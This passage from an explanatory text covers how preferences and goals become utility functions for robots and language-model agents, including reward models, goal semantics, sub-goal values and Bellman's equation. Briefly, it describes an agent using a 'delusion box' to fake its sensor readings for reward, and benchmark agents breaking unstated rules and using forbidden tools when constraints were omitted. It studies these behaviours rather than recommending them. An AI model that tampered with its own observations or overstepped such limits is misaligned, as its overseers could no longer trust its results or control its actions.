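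With more than two options, the reward model acts as a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks options by their average probability of winning a comparison. This ranking matches the Borda count, so a reward model trained on the five nurses' comparisons of night routes would rank east first, although most of the nurses prefer north.

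Borda also rewards dishonesty. If the three nurses who favour north pretend to like south better than east, north wins an average of 60% of its comparisons, south 50% and east 40%, so the three get the route they want. This may not be much of a problem for a company that pays raters to judge chatbot responses, but raters who care about the result have a reason to answer falsely.

Comparisons do recover the order of average utilities if hidden context adds random variation of the same well-behaved kind to every option, independently of the others. Variation from tired raters might roughly meet this condition, but variation between rich and poor students doesn't, because their disagreement is concentrated on particular responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences isn't always bad, since catering to whoever feels most strongly can be dangerous.

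They propose predicting a distribution of utilities for each response instead of one score. They tested this on data from Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but they did not give the model the criterion used for each comparison. They also collected pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

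| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version judges each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so a response that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other scores badly. It has roughly half the failures of a single score trained on the same data, but is two percentage points less accurate. The test measured how reward models rank responses and did not examine how a chatbot trained on those rankings behaves.

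A distribution can show that people disagree about a response, but not how strongly each side feels. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, the average difference in utility could be small with little variation, or ten times as large with ten times the variation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds coarse labels of each response's quality to the comparisons.

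### Whose judgements the data contain

If a majority of raters decides the order of two responses, the result depends on who the raters are. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines whose opinions seven openly available reward models favour, across groups defined by characteristics such as age, disability, race and religion. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnicity biases from human preference data into reward models for images. Its test pictures show people of different genders and ethnicities doing the same thing, such as baking. A model that consistently scores some genders or ethnicities higher has learned a preference unrelated to the activity. The scores alone don't show whether that bias came from the raters or from the network's earlier training.

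Recent methods try to keep raters' preferences apart. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, developers typically sort raters into groups by demographics or by patterns in their choices, and train a reward model for each group. A separate model for every person would need more data than most people provide. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead learns a small set of shared reward functions V₁ to V_K and describes each rater n by a mixture of them:

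rₙ = wₙ₁V₁ + wₙ₂V₂ + … + wₙₖV_K.

If V₁ measured speed and V₂ measured quiet, one nurse might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and another 0.3 and 0.7. A few comparisons could then be enough to estimate a new nurse's weights. The personal models then serve as possible jury members. Each person's weights add up to 1, which limits how much people's preferences can differ in strength. That limit is a convention for putting people's scales on a common footing, and the nurses' comparisons can't show that it is fair.

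These methods usually require records of which answers came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* describes a way to learn shared directions of preference without identifying the raters. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) offers a test of whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences from their past interactions.

Another approach is to write the reward in words that the person can check. In *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026), a language model asks someone a few questions about a task and drafts a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as "includes citations to recent studies". A piece of work is scored on how well it meets each criterion, and its total score is the weighted sum. The person can see the weights and change them without retraining the model. Masters and colleagues count a rubric as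 aligned if it ranks finished work in the same order as the person would. That is enough for choosing between two finished reports, but not for deciding on a gamble like the robot's insulin delivery, where the size of the differences between utilities also matters.

A chatbot can use a different reward for each user because each user gets a separate answer. The courier can do this for only some of its choices. It can bring each nurse her supplies in the order she prefers, but when it takes a corridor at night, everyone who sleeps there hears it. To choose a corridor, the hospital still has to combine the separate rewards, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights.

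## Turning a goal into a utility function

Hospital staff usually give a courier robot a goal, such as getting the insulin to the ward by two o'clock, rather than a ranking of gambles. A planning program can act on that goal without a utility function by looking for any plan that works. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, counted 67 papers on planning algorithms at three conferences in the 1990s and found that 55 treated every plan that reaches the goal as equally good.

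### When the likeliest plan is the best plan

If no plan is sure to work, an obvious rule is to choose the one most likely to reach the goal. Haddawy and Hanks showed that this rule always agrees with expected utility only when the utility function has just two values, a high value H for every outcome that meets the goal and a low value L for every outcome that doesn't. A plan's expected utility is then

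L + (H − L) × P(goal | plan),

which rises and falls with the probability of success.

With a third value, the plan with the highest expected utility may not be the one most likely to meet the goal. Suppose a quiet delivery is worth 1, a delivery that wakes the patients is worth 0.9 and a failed delivery is worth 0. A plan with a 92% chance of a noisy delivery has an expected utility of 0.828, while a plan with a 90% chance of a quiet one has 0.9, so the plan less likely to meet the goal is better. If the two kinds of success were closer in value, the same conflict would arise between plans with closer probabilities. Differences in value between failures have the same effect. A robot that stops in an empty corridor and a robot that knocks over a patient have both failed to deliver, but a hospital would not value the two outcomes equally.

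Costs create such differences in almost every real task. Suppose the long route to the ward succeeds with probability 0.92 and uses 10 units of battery charge, while the short route succeeds with probability 0.90 and uses 2 units. Let success be worth 1 and let each unit of charge cost c, whether or not the robot arrives. The routes are equally good when

0.92 − 10c = 0.90 − 2c,

which gives c = 0.0025. At a price of 0.001 per unit, the long route scores 0.910 and the short one 0.898. At 0.005, the long route scores 0.870 and the short one 0.890. The instruction to deliver insulin doesn't contain this price. A robot that follows only the instruction treats charge as free, so it will use any amount of it to raise the chance of success by a hair.

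### Deadlines, upkeep, partial success and costs

Haddawy and Hanks didn't want to give up goals altogether. A planner can work backwards from a goal to actions that would achieve it, whereas an arbitrary utility function may only let it propose complete plans and score them. Their model therefore keeps the goals, gives each one its own utility function and adds another function for resources such as time, fuel and wear:

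U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + k_R U_R.

The weights k determine how much of one goal the agent will sacrifice for another, or for a saving in resources.

This sum requires additive independence. Haddawy and Hanks's general model needs only *mutual utility independence*, which means that preferences between gambles on some of the attributes don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. With two attributes, the formula then gains one term, k₁₂U₁U₂, so two successes can be worth more or less together than the sum of their separate values. Insulin and syringes fail even this weaker test, because insulin is of no use to a ward without syringes. Haddawy and Hanks would treat the pair as two parts of a single goal. Because the condition concerns value and not chance, two goals can meet it even if no plan achieves both. In their example, a truck has to be at the depot by noon and also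 has to be clean, but the only road is muddy.

Inside each goal, the model separates what the agent should achieve from when it should achieve it. For a goal with a deadline, the utility is

U_G = Σ kₜ × u(aₜ),

where aₜ is the amount achieved at time t, u is the utility of that amount and kₜ is the weight for that time. Haddawy and Hanks imagine a warehouse that wants as many tomatoes as possible between 8 a.m. and midnight. Each hourly delivery up to noon has a weight of 1/10. From 1 p.m. the weight falls steadily, from 12/156 to 1/156 at midnight. These numbers come from two judgements. The buyer doesn't mind when in the morning the tomatoes arrive, and is indifferent between a steady supply all morning and the same steady supply for the rest of the day. The five morning weights and the twelve later ones therefore each add up to one half.

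For a single item such as a box of insulin, it is easier to ask the nurse directly for the utility of each arrival time. The 0.85 for insulin that arrives half an hour late is one point on the resulting curve. The nurse has to supply the rest, because the goal "by two o'clock" doesn't distinguish five past two from midnight.

Summing utility over time gives the wrong result when the goal requires only a limited amount. If the warehouse needs only 100 tons, the value of a 7 p.m. delivery depends on how much has already arrived. Haddawy and Hanks solve this by counting only the tons that don't take the total above 100. A hospital could use the same method for a cupboard that holds 40 boxes, so that the robot gains no utility by stacking more on the floor.

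Other goals require the agent to keep something true for a period, such as keeping a room between 65 and 75 degrees from nine to five. Haddawy and Hanks call these *maintenance goals*, and staying operational is one of them. They divide the period into intervals during which the relevant value stays constant, and add up a utility u(a, d) for each interval, where a is the value and d is how long it lasts. If the courier carries vaccines in a cooled compartment, a designer can then make one warm spell of forty minutes worse than four spells of ten minutes. But a plain sum can't represent the fact that further warmth no longer matters once the first long spell has ruined the vaccines.

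Success can also come in degrees without being a quantity. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of a robot that should put block B on a red block. They rank the possible results and give each a number: 0 if B isn't on any block, 0.7 if it is on a block of another colour, and 1 if it is on a red one. For the courier, the worst result might be leaving the medicines in the wrong ward, followed by leaving them on the right ward's desk, with the ward's locked cupboard as the best. Someone still has to decide whether to give the desk 0.7 or 0.1, which probably depends on who can get to it.

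To specify this kind of utility function for n goals, a designer needs two functions for each goal (one for degrees of success and one for timing), at least one function for resources, and n weights once the scale is fixed. This requires far less information than assigning a separate utility to every possible outcome, but the original instruction supplied only a small part of it.

An agent can sometimes rule out plans without knowing the exact weights in its utility function. In a larger tomato example, a farmer can choose between two trucks and several roads, and 41 plans are possible. Haddawy and Hanks ruled out 28 of them knowing only that the farmer prefers to use less fuel, deliver earlier and deliver more. For example, the closed truck takes longer on the valley road than on the mountain road and uses more fuel for the same load, so no weights could make the valley road the better choice.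 Choosing among the remaining 13 plans can require trade-offs, which depend on the weights. Haddawy and Hanks simply chose the weight on fuel, 0.02.

### A goal as a preference with all else equal

A less demanding way to connect goals with utilities is to treat a goal as partial information about someone's preferences. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, call a condition G a goal if a person likes any outcome with G at least as much as an otherwise identical outcome without G.

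Wellman and Doyle take a goal to mean only that the agent is better off achieving it when everything else is equal. The hungry monkey, a familiar example in planning research, shows why they include this condition. The monkey's goal is to have bananas, but it clearly doesn't prefer every outcome with bananas to every outcome without them. It might get the bananas after a week's work, find them rotten, or slip on a peel on the way. It might also go without bananas but win the lottery ten years later. A planner that looks only at whether the monkey has bananas would overlook these differences.

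A weakness of their definition is that whether a condition counts as a goal depends on how we describe outcomes. Suppose someone prefers wearing a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not wearing one otherwise. If the description of an outcome records separately whether she wears a raincoat and whether she is out in the rain, neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal. Now suppose we replace the entry for rain with two others, "raincoat and no rain" and "no raincoat and no rain". In dry weather, exactly one of these is true, and putting on the coat changes both, so we can no longer change whether she wears it while keeping everything else equal. The only comparisons left are those in the rain, where she prefers the coat, so wearing a raincoat is now a goal even though her preferences haven't changed.

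Wellman and Doyle prove that when a condition's appeal depends on circumstances, one choice of description can make the condition a goal and another can make its opposite a goal. They suggest looking for a more fundamental goal, such as staying dry, or including the circumstances in the goal, as in "wear a raincoat when it rains". A hospital that tells its courier "be in your dock" has the same problem, because docking is good when the battery is low but bad when a ward is waiting. An engineer who translates the instruction into a standing bonus for being docked has mistaken a conditional preference for an unconditional one.

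Even well-chosen goals leave most outcomes unranked. A list of goals ranks one outcome at least as high as another only if the first achieves every goal the second does and the two are the same in every respect the goals don't cover. Getting insulin to intensive care and getting it to surgery are separate goals, so the list doesn't determine which ward comes first. The long and short routes also remain unranked if the list doesn't mention battery charge, because they use different amounts of it. If charge is on the list, choosing a route still means trading charge against the chance of success. Wellman and Doyle conclude that someone has to specify how strongly the person prefers each goal and how the goals interact. They also warn that achieving a goal can lower expected utility through its side effects.

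This reading of goals is the most faithful because it attributes to people only the preferences they have expressed, but it is the least useful to a robot that must act immediately. With Haddawy and Hanks's model, the robot can choose in every case, but only because the designer has supplied the missing preferences.

### Goals that no plan reaches for certain

Engineers have proposed several standard rules for trading the chance of success against cost, so that they don't have to interview the people involved each time. In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) test such rules on an example in which a person wants to cross a river. She can walk 10,000 metres to a bridge and cross safely, or walk a shorter distance and swim. If she swims, the current may carry her towards a waterfall, but the danger is smaller the further upstream she starts.

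One popular rule picks the plans with the highest probability of success and uses cost only to break ties. It always chooses the bridge for her, even if swimming after 9,000 metres is almost perfectly safe. Freire and Delgado prove that the rule can accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability. It violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom, as does a strict order of authority among principals.

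Another rule is to minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal, which works when some plan is certain to succeed. If the agent might get stuck forever, the expected cost is no longer well defined, so engineers let it give up at a fixed penalty D. For the courier, the long route then has an expected cost of 10 + 0.08D and the short route 2 + 0.10D, so the long route is better when D is above 400. This is equivalent to the earlier trade-off, because 400 is 1/0.0025. Freire and Delgado object that no single D makes the agent put the goal first in every problem. For example, with D at 400, a delivery that costs 500 units counts as worse than no delivery.

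A planner can also avoid trade-offs by using a threshold. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013) describes a planner that looks for a plan with a success probability of at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. The idea comes from the engineering of risky systems, where people may find it impossible or undesirable to specify a utility function. If ε is 0.10, both of the courier's routes meet the threshold. At 0.09 only the long one does, and at 0.05 neither does.

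*Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020) compares two utility functions for the same tasks, probability of success and efficiency. Efficiency gives an action a utility of 1 divided by its cost if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If we score the courier's whole trip this way, the long route gets 0.92/10 = 0.092 and the short one 0.90/2 = 0.45. But a riskier trip that uses 1 unit and fails half the time would get 0.5 and beat both. Efficiency is a sensible measure for tasks that use few resources and that the robot can repeat, but a bad one for delivering the last box of insulin, because the robot can't try again if it fails.

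Freire and Delgado's own proposal, *GUBS* (Goals with Utility-Based Semantic), adds a fixed bonus K for success to a utility for cost:

U = u(cost) + K if the agent reaches the goal, and U = u(cost) if it doesn't.

The function u falls as cost rises but stays between two limits. If K is larger than the distance between the limits, even the most expensive success ranks above the cheapest failure. Between two successes, the cheaper one wins. The agent can still accept a slightly riskier plan that is much cheaper, because it maximises the expectation of U. Freire and Delgado also calculate how far this can go. If the limits are 1 apart, a plan with success probability p′ can beat a plan with a higher probability p only if

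p′/p > K/(K + 1).

With K = 1, a plan that is certain to succeed can lose to one that succeeds just over half the time but uses far fewer resources. With K above 89, a plan with a 0.89 chance of success can't beat one with a 0.90 chance, whatever resources each uses.

For the courier, we can use the cost function from Freire and Delgado's experiments, u(cost) = e^(−0.1 × cost). The long route then has a utility of 0.37 + 0.92K and the short route 0.82 + 0.90K. The rules give these answers:

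| Rule | Long route (0.92, 10 units) | Short route (0.90, 2 units) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability first, then cost | 0.92 | 0.90 | Long |
| Expected cost, penalty D = 100 | 18 | 12 | Short |
| Expected cost, penalty D = 1,000 | 90 | 102 | Long |
| Threshold, ε = 0.10 | passes | passes | Either |
| Efficiency | 0.092 | 0.45 | Short |
| GUBS, K = 10 | 9.57 | 9.82 | Short |
| GUBS, K = 30 | 27.97 | 27.82 | Long |

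Both values of K put the goal first in Freire and Delgado's sense, but the robot takes a different corridor under each. Its choice changes at a K of about 22.5, and the instruction specifies neither that threshold nor the earlier figure of 0.0025.

GUBS is still an improvement on putting probability first, because it obeys the axioms and doesn't make cost irrelevant. One drawback is that the best action depends on how much the agent has already spent, so the planner must track past costs. With the cost function above, the first unit of charge lowers utility by about 0.095, but the fifty-first lowers it by only about 0.0006. A courier that has already used a lot of charge will therefore keep attempting a delivery almost regardless of how much more charge it uses.

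This happens because a function that keeps falling but never passes a lower limit has to flatten out. Flattening also affects the agent's attitude to risk. With this u, the courier would rather toss a coin between using no charge and using 20 units than use 10 units for certain. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) criticises most planners for ignoring risk and minimising average cost even where people would care about rare but enormous losses of money, equipment or life. A goal doesn't specify an attitude to risk, so whoever chooses the formula also chooses the attitude, perhaps without noticing.

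It is also doubtful that every success should outrank every failure. A robot that blocks the only working lift for three hours and then delivers a box of bandages has reached its goal, but most hospitals would rather it had given up. The rule with a penalty allows that preference, while GUBS with a large K rules it out.

### When the robot's picture of the world changes

All these formulas assume that the agent can tell whether an outcome meets the goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. For example, a machine that has learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and its utility function might calculate temperature from the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined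 atoms, the function has nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of what exists.

His solution is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, using a function φ. The old utility function U gives a utility to every old state, so the agent can value a new state by taking the expected value of U over that distribution. De Blanc chooses φ, together with a translation in the other direction, so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings. A computer searches for the pair of translations with the smallest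 total error.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten searches, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, the second position matched the old second, and the fourth matched the old third. The new middle position was split almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and all other positions get 0, as most people would expect.

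The result would be less reassuring if the hospital had told the robot to wait at the third of the four positions. De Blanc's translation would give the fourth position in the new corridor a utility of 1 and the third only about 0.5, so the robot would wait at the fourth. That would be right if the hospital meant "one step from the far end" and wrong if it meant "outside the third door". Both instructions picked out the same place in the old model, so the old utility function doesn't distinguish them. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it requires too much computation for large ones.

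One way to avoid translation is to define utility over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because readings are only a stand-in for what the designers care about. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes a second problem, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had illustrated with an imaginary device called a *delusion box* that lets an agent alter its own sensor readings. They argued that an agent whose utility depends only on its observations would use the box to show itself perfect results. For example, a courier that gets a point for each scanned label would feed itself images of labels.

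Hibbard proposes to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its surroundings from everything it has observed and done. It then applies the utility function to the state of the world that the model describes. Since the agent is unsure of that state, it takes an average:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where h is the history of its actions and observations, q is the model it has learned and z is a possible history of hidden states in that model.

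In Hibbard's main example, the world contains three hidden switches that follow a nearly regular pattern. The agent can see two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace its view of the two switches with anything, but it doesn't, because its guesses would get worse. The pattern breaks at random about once in a hundred steps, and the agent would no longer see when. A courier built this way would gain nothing from fake labels, because they would make it less certain where the medicine is.

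Hibbard points out a gap in the argument. In a world without randomness, an agent that has learned the exact model can predict everything without further observation, so it has no reason to protect its sensors. He also gives examples rather than a general proof.

A designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard therefore has the designer write descriptions, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to some part of the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning until something does. The matches can also change as the model improves. The method moves de Blanc's problem to the matching step, where a program has to decide which pattern in a learned model counts as health. Hibbard expects this to work for machines in the physical world, because their designers know enough about that world to write good descriptions.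 This is plausible for insulin boxes and cupboards, but less so for a patient's comfort.

### How language-model agents fill the gaps

Agents built on language models receive their goals as ordinary sentences, and their designers don't write a utility function for each request. Recent experiments measure what these agents do when the stated goal leaves something out.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or producing a sales report. One version was complete. In the others, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request for the number of lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary, or named the file without saying what to produce. In a scheduling task, the researchers deleted the rule against looking at protected information.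 They ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its actions, for a total of 20,160 runs. Every version was scored against the complete instructions:

| Instructions | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both | Both, if someone had answered the agent's questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
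| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

In the last row, where the constraints were removed, the agents finished as many tasks as before, but in every finished task they broke a rule that the complete instructions contained. Nobody had told them the rule, so they weren't disobeying it. The researchers had also made forbidden tools available, so the figure doesn't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work. But it does show that the agents didn't apply typical limits on their own. They behaved much like a planner with a two-valued utility function, which gives a finished task the same value however the agent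 finished it.

Missing goals cause more visible failures. The agent produces the wrong thing or stops to ask a question. Nobody answered questions in these experiments, so stopping to ask counted as not finishing. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues gave each run that asked a question the average result for the same task with complete instructions. Success would then have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal, but only from 0% to 3.2% with missing constraints, because agents asked about constraints too rarely for answers to help much. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in one harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

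Agents that write research reports have a similar weakness. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected questions that three junior researchers had put to such an agent and later rewritten. In 176 cases the rewrite added something, most often the scope (a period, place or population), a technical term or a preference about the answer. The experimenters then removed such details from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents.

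Leaving out the scope or blurring a technical term in the user's question usually made the reports answer the original question significantly less well. Leaving out a preference mattered less. The cited sources supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so checking the citations would not reveal that a report had answered the wrong question. The agents also took fewer search words from the user's question and used more that appeared in neither the question nor anything they had read. Nobody had asked the user about their preferences, and Wen and colleagues infer that the agents filled the gaps with expectations from their training.

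Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because agents may notice only the worst gaps, as Wen and colleagues suggest, and those questions would be harder to answer well anyway. A stated assumption at least lets the user see how the agent interpreted the question.

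*LHAW* (2026), another test of incomplete instructions, concludes that current agents cannot reliably recognise missing information or ask only when the answer justifies the interruption. Deciding whether to ask requires both noticing that something is missing and having utilities to compare. The courier that was unsure whether a nurse wanted insulin or dressings could work out that asking was worthwhile, because it knew how much utility the right order would add and how much an interruption would subtract. An agent that doesn't suspect a rule exists can't make that calculation. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to begin by stating which operations and data the agent may use, and then to describe the result they want.

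## Passing utilities down to sub-goals

Most of a courier robot's choices are about intermediate steps, such as whether to turn left, wait for a lift or stop at its dock, rather than about finished deliveries. Nobody has assigned utilities to these steps, which matter only because of the results they lead to. A *sub-goal*, such as a charged battery, is a condition that an agent pursues because it makes a further goal more likely or easier to reach, so its value has to come from that further goal.

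### From chess positions to Bellman's equation

A chess player can't follow every line of play to checkmate, so she has to judge positions partway through the game. Wellman and Doyle take the right measure, the probability that a position leads to a win, from a 1962 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. By this measure, a queen is worth only the chance of winning that it adds. The nine-pawn value that beginners learn for a queen is a rule of thumb for typical positions, and giving up the queen is the best move when doing so forces mate.

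Wellman and Doyle point out that winning isn't everything even in chess, because games can end in a draw and may belong to a tournament. Suppose that from the same position, a player can choose a risky line of play with a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of a loss, or a safer line with a 10% chance of a win, 80% of a draw and 10% of a loss. If a draw counts half, both lines are worth 0.5. If the player needs only a draw to take the tournament, the safer line is worth 0.9 and the risky one 0.5. If the player must win, the safer line is worth 0.1 and the risky one 0.5.

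Richard Bellman found a general way to calculate such values. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), he considered any process in which someone makes decisions at several stages and wants the best final state. Listing every possible plan and comparing the results soon becomes impractical. With three actions at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences. If chance plays a part, a plan must also give an action for every situation that might arise at each step. With 20 possible situations at each step, there are 3²⁰⁰ plans, far too many for any computer to list.

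Bellman's answer was that a decision-maker never needs the whole sequence in advance, only a rule for what to do in the current state. His *principle of optimality* states that, whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. The calculation can therefore start at the end and work backwards:

V₀(s) = U(s)

Vₙ(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₙ₋₁(s′)

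Vₙ(s) is the value of being in state s with n steps left. With no steps left, this is the utility of the final state. With one step left, the agent averages the possible final utilities for each action and takes the highest average. It then uses those values to find the values with two steps left, and so on. For 20 states, three actions and ten steps, this means calculating 600 averages.

Many agents also collect rewards along the way. The equation then becomes

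V(s) = the maximum over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. As Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, put it in words, the value of a state under the best policy equals the expected return from the best action in that state. Good's measure is the special case with a utility of 1 for a win, 0 for anything else and no rewards before the end.

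Bellman applied the method to what he called games of survival, in which two players each try to ruin the other. The value of holding a given sum of money is the probability of winning the contest from there. In a simple version, the players toss a coin for one chip at a time, with ten chips between them. If the coin is fair, each extra chip raises a player's chance of winning by ten percentage points. If a player wins only 40% of the tosses, her first chip gives her less than a 1% chance of winning the contest, while her tenth raises her chance from 66% to 100%. So a chip's value depends on the coin and on how many chips she already holds.

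### What a charged battery is worth

Suppose the courier robot has one delivery to make. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if its battery is charged and 0.4 if the battery is low. An on-time delivery has a utility of 1, a late one 0.8, and a failed one 0. Charging the battery first makes the delivery late.

The robot works backwards, first valuing the state it would be in after charging. From there it has a 0.9 chance of a delivery worth 0.8, so that state is worth 0.72. If it leaves at once, it has a 0.4 chance of a delivery worth 1, so leaving is worth 0.4. The robot should therefore charge, although its utility function does not include battery level.

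That conclusion depends on the charger. If the charger works with probability q and otherwise wastes the same amount of time, charging first is worth

0.72q + 0.32(1 − q) = 0.32 + 0.4q,

where 0.32 is the value of setting off late with a low battery. This beats 0.4 only if q is above 0.2. The conclusion also depends on the delay. If a late delivery has utility d, charging with a reliable charger is worth 0.9d, which beats 0.4 only if d is above about 0.44. For insulin that a patient needs within minutes, the robot should leave with the battery it has.

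We can also ask how much better off the robot would be if it found its battery already charged:

| Situation | Value if charged | Value if low | Worth of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, charger works | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| On time, charger broken | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Already late, no time to charge | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| No delivery left to make | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sub-goal has no fixed utility. Having a charged battery, for example, is worth less when the charger works, because the robot could then recharge with only a delay. If an engineer wrote "+0.5 for a full battery" into the utility function, that value would be right for one row of the table and wrong for the other three.

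The same thing happens when the work never ends. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them or go back to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat, because someone then has to rescue it.

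The chapter leaves the other numbers open, so this example assumes that a search brings in two cans on average, a wait brings in one, and the discount factor is 0.9. It also assumes that a search has an even chance of draining a full battery to low, and an even chance of stranding a robot whose battery is already low. Solving Bellman's equation gives a value of 13.8 for a full battery and 12.4 for a low one, so a full battery is worth 1.4 cans more than a low one. If people get tidier and a wait brings in 1.9 cans, the difference falls to 0.2 and a robot with a low battery does best never to recharge, even though the battery and charger have not changed.

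All these values assume that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. If the courier's software never sends it to the charger, being at the pharmacy with a low battery is worth 0.4, not 0.72. An estimate of a situation's value based on watching an agent continue from it therefore depends on that agent's abilities as well as the situation.

### Splitting a goal into parts

Planning programs often skip these calculations and divide a goal into pieces. They pursue "A and B" by pursuing A and then B, and "A or B" by picking one to pursue. Wellman and Doyle show that this can go wrong even when the whole is a proper goal, meaning that people like having it at least as much as not having it, all else being equal.

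They state the result without printing a proof, but one counterexample for each case is enough. Suppose the goal is "insulin on the ward and the ward's fridge working". Insulin without a fridge spoils, so it is better left in the pharmacy. The hospital's utilities might be:

| | Fridge working | Fridge broken |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin on the ward | 1 | 0 |
| Insulin in the pharmacy | 0.5 | 0.3 |

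We test whether the combination is a goal by keeping the state of the fridge fixed and making the combination true. This is possible only if the fridge works, and utility then rises from 0.5 to 1, so the combination is a goal. For "insulin on the ward" by itself, we must also test the case where the fridge is broken. Delivering the insulin then lowers utility from 0.3 to 0, so "insulin on the ward" is not a goal by itself, even though it is part of one.

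When a goal has the form "A or B", A may not be a goal on its own, because getting both A and B can be harmful. Suppose a patient needs one dose, and either of two robots can bring it. "The first robot delivers or the second robot delivers" is a goal, because one dose is better than none. But "the first robot delivers" is not a goal on its own, because if the second robot has already delivered, a busy nurse might give the patient a double dose.

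The rule also fails in the other direction. According to Wellman and Doyle, two conditions can each be a goal while their combination is not, under some other way of describing the outcomes.

Bellman's method avoids this trap because it values insulin on the ward only for what it leads to. If the fridge works with probability f, delivering is worth f and holding back is worth 0.5f + 0.3(1 − f). Delivering therefore gains 0.5 if the fridge works and loses 0.3 if it doesn't, so the robot should deliver if f is above 0.375.

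Splitting goals is still useful. Wellman and Doyle value goals because goals narrow a planner's search and tell it when to stop, and a planner that considered every consequence of every step might never finish. They conclude that designers have to add assumptions that make the splitting valid, for example that the desirability of each part doesn't depend on the others. That assumption is reasonable for bandages and clean sheets but not for insulin and fridges, so the designer has to check it for each pair.

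### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

Backward calculation starts from a utility for the final result or from a reward for each step. Reinforcement learning mostly uses rewards. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues proved that a reward based only on the latest step can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences obey a fifth axiom in addition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four.

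In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagined a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to perform a task. Alice might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. A ranking of trajectories can describe a task with a fallback, such as reaching the goal safely in fewer than 30 steps or, failing that, reaching a sub-goal in fewer than 20. They found tasks of each kind that no reward can express if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

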